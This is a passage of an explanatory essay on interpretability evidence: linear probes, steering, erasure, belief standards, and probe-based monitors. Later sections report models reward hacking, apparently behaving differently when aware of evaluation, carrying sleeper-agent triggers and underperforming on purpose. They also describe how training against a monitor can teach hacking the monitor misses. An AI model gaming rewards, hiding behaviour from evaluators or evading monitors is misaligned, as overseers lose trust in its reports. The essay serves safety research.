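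Such baselines matter because priority can correlate with other features of a prompt. Suppose half of the conflicts concern format and half concern topic, and that the model follows the system prompt in 90 per cent of the format conflicts and the user in 90 per cent of the topic conflicts. A classifier given only the kind of conflict would then have a balanced accuracy of 0.90. A probe scoring 0.92 would add very little to this baseline, and one scoring 0.81 would do worse. Balanced accuracy corrects for one outcome being more common overall, but not for this kind of correlation.

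The most accurate of the three methods may not give the best direction for steering. The centroid line in Marks and Tegmark's 13B model and Shafran and Geva's causal probes both steered better than ordinary probes that were at least as accurate, so both kinds of direction are worth trying here. But neither study tested conflicting instructions, so the choice should depend on which direction most reliably changes the instruction the model follows when all are scaled to the same length.

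### When steering and erasing disagree

Even two interventions on the same concept can support different conclusions about whether a model uses it. In a May 2026 study of a medical task, steering failed to correct the model's errors, which seems to suggest that the model doesn't use the concept. But erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which seems to suggest that it does.

Both could happen in a model that relies on the concept completely. Suppose a model sorts equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent cases using the score

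s = z + noise

where z is +1 for urgent cases and −1 for the others, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers "urgent" if s is above zero. It is right 84 per cent of the time. Erasing z leaves only noise, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Steering by adding 1 to every score raises accuracy on urgent cases to 98 per cent but lowers it on the others to 50, for an average of 74. A fixed shift can't improve the model's judgement, because it moves every case the same way.

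Steering can also fail because it is too weak or applied at the wrong layer, as the single-layer awareness experiments may illustrate, or because the model lacks a fact that the steering vector can't supply. If steering fails to correct errors, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a concept.

A loss of 3.6 points is also only modest evidence that the model uses the concept. As in the removal tests on BERT, the evidence would be stronger if erasing matched random directions caused almost no loss and the new errors fell mainly on cases where the concept matters.

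### Putting activations into words

Natural-language readouts of activations, which Anthropic described in May 2026, offer another kind of evidence on unspoken awareness. A probe scores one concept the researcher chose in advance, whereas a readout gives a description that might mention a test even if the model's own reasoning doesn't. The description could be wrong or include more than the activation contains, so it needs checking too.

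Anthropic's later audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 also used internal readouts, as cheema describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

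The UK institute's 96 per cent counts runs where the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, whether or not this affected what it did, so it is not comparable with the 43 per cent. The judge's score is closer to a causal claim, but it is still an interpretation of a transcript, because nobody changed the model's awareness to see whether its choice would change. cheema objects that Anthropic's published assessment gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness altered the model's behaviour.

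An experiment could estimate this by running the same scenarios with edits that raise and lower evaluation awareness. Given what Feng and colleagues found, it would also need a version of each edit that leaves the refusal direction unchanged. Otherwise, a model might become less safe only because the edit weakened its tendency to refuse.

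## Which evidence supports which claim about a representation

Evaluation awareness is the last of the eight cases. In each, two or more measurements of the same model seemed to support different conclusions about a concept.

| Case | Where the measurements agreed | Where they conflicted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech in ELMo | Linear and multilayer probes were about equally accurate | The linear probe was far more selective | The multilayer probe is better at memorising a tag for each word |
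| Moral language in OLMo | Accuracy and rescaled margins levelled off | Raw margins kept falling | The activations shrank |
| Correct and incorrect answers | Probes were accurate on each task | Class separation often peaked at the input, and probe directions differed between tasks | Answers ended in different tokens, and noise and nuisance attributes varied by task |
| Types of reasoning in Qwen | Accuracy and class separation were nearly perfect | Accuracy fell to chance after a control for format | Each type came from one benchmark, so the control removed the label too |
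| A secret bit in a deception game | Two probes separated its values when the model lied | One of them ranked the values backwards | The truth and the prescribed answer were identical in that probe's training data |
| Grammar in BERT | Probes could read all six properties | Removing some properties ruined word prediction, while removing others hardly mattered | The method deleted hundreds of directions for some properties and a few dozen for others |
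| Truth in Llama 2 13B | The centroid line and the logistic probe were about equally accurate | The centroid line steered answers much more | The logistic direction tilts away from correlated features, which shortens the edit |
| Evaluation awareness in open models | Probe scores stayed high when prompts changed | The model's own answers fell below chance, and edits to awareness also changed refusals | The added text favoured one answer, and some awareness neurons also promote refusal |

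Most of these explanations lie in the data or the measurement, not in the model. Agreement between tests can mislead for the same reason, as it did for types of reasoning. The number of criteria a concept passes is therefore a poor guide to whether a model represents it. Asking what each test could have shown is more useful, and several researchers have proposed standards for this.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

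*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property. An activation misrepresents the property when later layers treat an input as having a label it doesn't have. Harding includes this third criterion because a representation should help explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

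A representation passes the test for carrying information about a concept if a probe trained on it has low loss on held-out data. Harding argues that success on unseen examples rules out a coincidental correlation. But the reasoning benchmarks showed that a correlation can be reliable on held-out data and still have nothing to do with the concept.

The test for use is an edit a(x) to the activation x. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. For every plausible and successful probe g, the edit must make the predicted label less certain:

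H(g(a(x))) > H(g(x))

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model uses the property. For example, suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing grammatical number should bring both closer to 50. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but not because it had lost number.

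No one can train every plausible probe or check every other property, so Harding recommends sampling several probes and comparing an edit's side effects with those of random edits. INLP, the removal method from the BERT experiments, meets neither condition. It considers only linear probes, and it makes their predictions completely uncertain when a smaller change would be enough, without protecting other properties. If two properties always occur together, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

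Harding's entropy condition can also be too weak. Suppose a logistic probe with no offset gives an activation a score of 4, or 98 per cent confidence. Halving the activation's component along the probe direction lowers the score to 2 and the confidence to 88 per cent, which raises the entropy from 0.13 to 0.53 bits. This edit meets the condition, but applying it to every activation leaves the labels as easy to decode as before. A later layer that responds only to the sign of the score would behave the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the property. Retraining the probe after the edit would show that the labels can still be decoded.

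A researcher can test for misrepresentation by editing the activation so that the probes' predictions move toward the input's true label, then checking whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, editing the activation to represent the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

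This differs from ordinary steering because the edit depends on each input's label. In the earlier example of sorting urgent cases, adding the same amount to every score lowered accuracy from 84 to 74 per cent. Moving each score by that amount toward its correct side would raise accuracy to 98 per cent. But that edit gives the model the answer, so the test is more informative when the property is only one step toward the answer, as part of speech is for judging grammaticality.

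Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and expects real experiments to meet them only approximately.

### Does the probe respond to the right change?

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, divide decodability into two grades and add a test of influence on behaviour. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. Their definitions apply to any numerical feature, such as the height of the object that the instruction names:

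- A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it with low error on new examples from the training distribution.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after a change to the input that alters its true value. If the instruction switches from a red mug to a blue bowl, the probe should report the height of the bowl.
- It is steerable if moving the activation along the probe direction, until the probe reads the new value, makes the model act as it would if the input had really changed.

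For a probe with weights w, the steering edit is x ← x + (new value − old value)w/‖w‖².

The researchers applied these tests to task progress, which they define as the share of time remaining. A probe on the first layer reached an R² of 0.95. But when they changed the instruction from "pear" to "apple" and kept the images the same, the probe's output hardly changed. By their definitions, this probe showed weak but not strong decodability.

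Another possible explanation is that the probe correctly tracked progress on what the robot was doing. In a separate test with changed instructions, the robot reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. Whether a feature counts as strongly decodable depends on what the researcher treats as its true value, and here that was progress on the instructed task.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress. The probe responded to the swaps, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33, partly because it used a layer where progress is harder to read. They conclude that progress is strongly decodable, but the result does not meet their own definition of that term because the probe was trained on the kind of change used to test it.

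Steering the model's representation of progress up by 20 per cent at the first layer did not change probe readings at later layers or bring the robot's actions closer to those from later in a demonstration. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one direction, layer and strength. The test was also demanding because the right action later in a task depends on the positions of the arm and object, which steering doesn't change.

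Nevertheless, the first-layer probe shows that a signal can be useful for monitoring without passing the stronger tests. The researchers compared the probe's reading with the progress they expected from the time elapsed and raised an alarm when the robot fell too far behind. On episodes with kinds of camera-image corruption that none of the detectors had trained on, the probe's AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.894 for the best detector trained on labelled examples of other corruptions. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.851, below the best trained detector's 0.917.

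### Four verdicts on the same activations

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) judge four claims separately. They had three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B) add and multiply numbers of up to two digits, and examined the activations at the token just before the answer. Each judgment applies to one combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing.

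A concept counts as decodable if the average activations for its values differ more than they would under random relabelling. This tests class separation rather than held-out accuracy. The test for shape is whether the activations fit a named curve or surface, such as a circle or a helix, better than a smooth curve that doesn't repeat.

The test for ownership is to remove the directions of related concepts and fit the shape again. If the evidence for the shape rises, the concept owns the shape. Otherwise, the concept inherits it. The test for causal use is to replace the activation's component in the shape's directions with its average, then compare the effect on the answer with the effect of doing the same in random subspaces of the same size.

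Without preprocessing, 89 per cent of 1,620 combinations were decodable. Across all three preprocessing settings, 1,330 combinations received an ownership verdict, and only 253 (19 per cent) owned their shape. Only 46 passed all four tests. Owned shapes affected the answer about as often as inherited ones (41 and 42 per cent). The verdicts on ownership and causal use therefore disagreed in about 600 of the 1,330 cases, as often as would be expected if they were unrelated.

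The large number of inherited shapes partly follows from arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. The average activation for each final digit is therefore a weighted average of the average activations for the ones-digit products that end in it. Removing the product's directions should remove most of the digit's too, whatever the model computes. The final digit inherited its shape in all 30 of its verdicts, but the design largely determines that result, as it does for the format control on reasoning types. For a core set of concepts, the shape correlated with the concept's values about as strongly after removal as before, on average, so an inherited verdict doesn't mean that the shape disappeared.

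Kumar and colleagues' experiment does show how geometry can help with causal tests, because it identified a smaller part of the activation that accounted for much of the effect on accuracy. Removing the full set of probe directions, which had a median of nine dimensions, lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 points. Removing only the shape's directions, of which there were at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points.

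### Five claims and the evidence they need

The standards disagree about what to call a representation, but together they help separate five claims that researchers make on the basis of probes.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What geometry can add |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | Held-out accuracy, with controls for anything else that could predict the label | Whether a linear or distance-based method can read it |
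| A monitor will detect the behaviour in deployment | Detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, on new kinds of data and later versions of the model | How close scores lie to the threshold, relative to their spread |
| The model uses the concept | An edit that changes the concept, spares other properties and changes the output as expected | Which directions to edit |
| The model believes or knows something | Evidence of use, plus readings that fit together and match the model's errors as well as its correct answers | Whether the same direction works across subjects |
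| The concept is absent | Failure of several kinds of probe across layers and tokens, using a method that finds similar concepts known to be present | Whether the class averages are equal, which leaves logistic regression nothing to learn |

It is especially hard to show that a model does not represent a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists inferring absence from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. Geometry can't establish absence either, because a model may represent a concept even when the class averages are equal or the classes are weakly separated. Still, probe accuracy can be low because the concept really is absent, as may have been the case for the model trained to underperform at mathematics.

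### When accuracy is enough

A monitor meant only to detect a behaviour doesn't need to read a concept the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this argument with sleeper agents, models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from pairs of short exchanges, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour to build it, but its AUROC for the triggered behaviour was over 99 per cent.

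The researchers' own explanation is that triggered and ordinary activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector is no less useful for those models, but this makes it risky to expect the same performance on a model whose bad behaviour arose without a planted trigger. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, for instance, a probe that ranked prompted lies well did worse on models trained to conceal something.

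Probe accuracy can support a claim that a probe is useful for monitoring if it stays high on new distributions, but AUROC alone can't show how useful the alarms will be. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. About 99 per cent of its alarms are correct if half of all transcripts are bad, but that falls to about 8 per cent if only one in a thousand is bad.

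The model may also change after the probe is trained. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) reports a favourable case with a monitor for reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Qu prepared the monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, without any examples of the model's own reward hacking. After reinforcement learning made the hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it.

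Including a monitor's verdicts in the reward can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses, according to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper's examples are monitors that read text, but probes could have the same problem, so a probe that worked before such training needs testing again afterwards.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts probes for early detection but not for judging whether a model is safe. This distinction is reasonable because a false alarm only leads to a second look, while judging a model safe because a probe detects nothing relies on something close to a claim that the model doesn't represent what the probe was trained to detect.

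### What a claim about belief requires

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate, coherent (roughly, it should classify related statements consistently), and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each requirement to varying degrees.

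Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on language models. A person's choice between bets can show which outcome they think is more likely, but a language model can't receive the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true might help it predict text. They leave open whether any model has a representation that meets their requirements.

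Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe detects belief, because researchers usually measure it against the facts rather than against what the model believes. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 per cent of a set of statements. A perfect belief probe would agree with the facts 90 per cent of the time, so a probe that agrees with them 97 per cent of the time must differ from the model's beliefs on at least 7 per cent of the statements. The model's mistakes are therefore particularly useful for testing a belief probe, and Harding's misrepresentation test applies to these cases.

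Researchers at AI companies already use the language of belief. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. They report cases where Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, and they corroborated their case studies with independent methods. A corroborated description is stronger evidence than a description alone, but it supports a claim about belief only if the checks also show that the signal is coherent and that Claude uses it.

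### Do models "know" when they are reward hacking?

In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*. The company's researchers examined three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts. The reward hacking included copying solutions from memory and reasoning about hidden tests.

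The evidence for "know" starts with a direction in the models' activations, the line between the centroids of two sets of simple synthetic code examples. To check what this direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about a machine learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Goodfire also reports that probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning.

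The evidence supports the claim that information about reward hacking is available in the activations. Because the texts describe cheating in ordinary prose, the direction is unlikely to reflect only a quirk of the synthetic code. The detection results also support the monitoring claim, subject to the usual conditions on thresholds, new data and training against the probe. Catching hacks that a text monitor misses is especially relevant, because a probe that only duplicates such a monitor adds little.

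Neither the texts nor the detection results can show that the model uses the signal. That would take an intervention, such as Qu's steering of the coding model with the same representation the monitor used. The steering suppressed hacking while preserving successful honest answers. This is evidence that the representation can influence hacking, but not that the unedited model relies on it.

The evidence also doesn't show that a model knows it is reward hacking. In both texts, someone or something else cheats, so the direction may respond to cheating as a topic. If so, the score could rise when a model reads about hidden tests, or when it considers a shortcut and rejects it. Goodfire puts "know" in quotation marks in the body of the article, but not in the title.

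Determining whether a probe tracks hacking or the model's belief that it is hacking would require examples where the two differ. A model might exploit a scoring bug while believing its solution is legitimate, or believe it has found a forbidden shortcut when the shortcut is allowed. A probe that tracks the model's belief should score low in the first case and high in the second, while a probe that tracks hacking should do the reverse.
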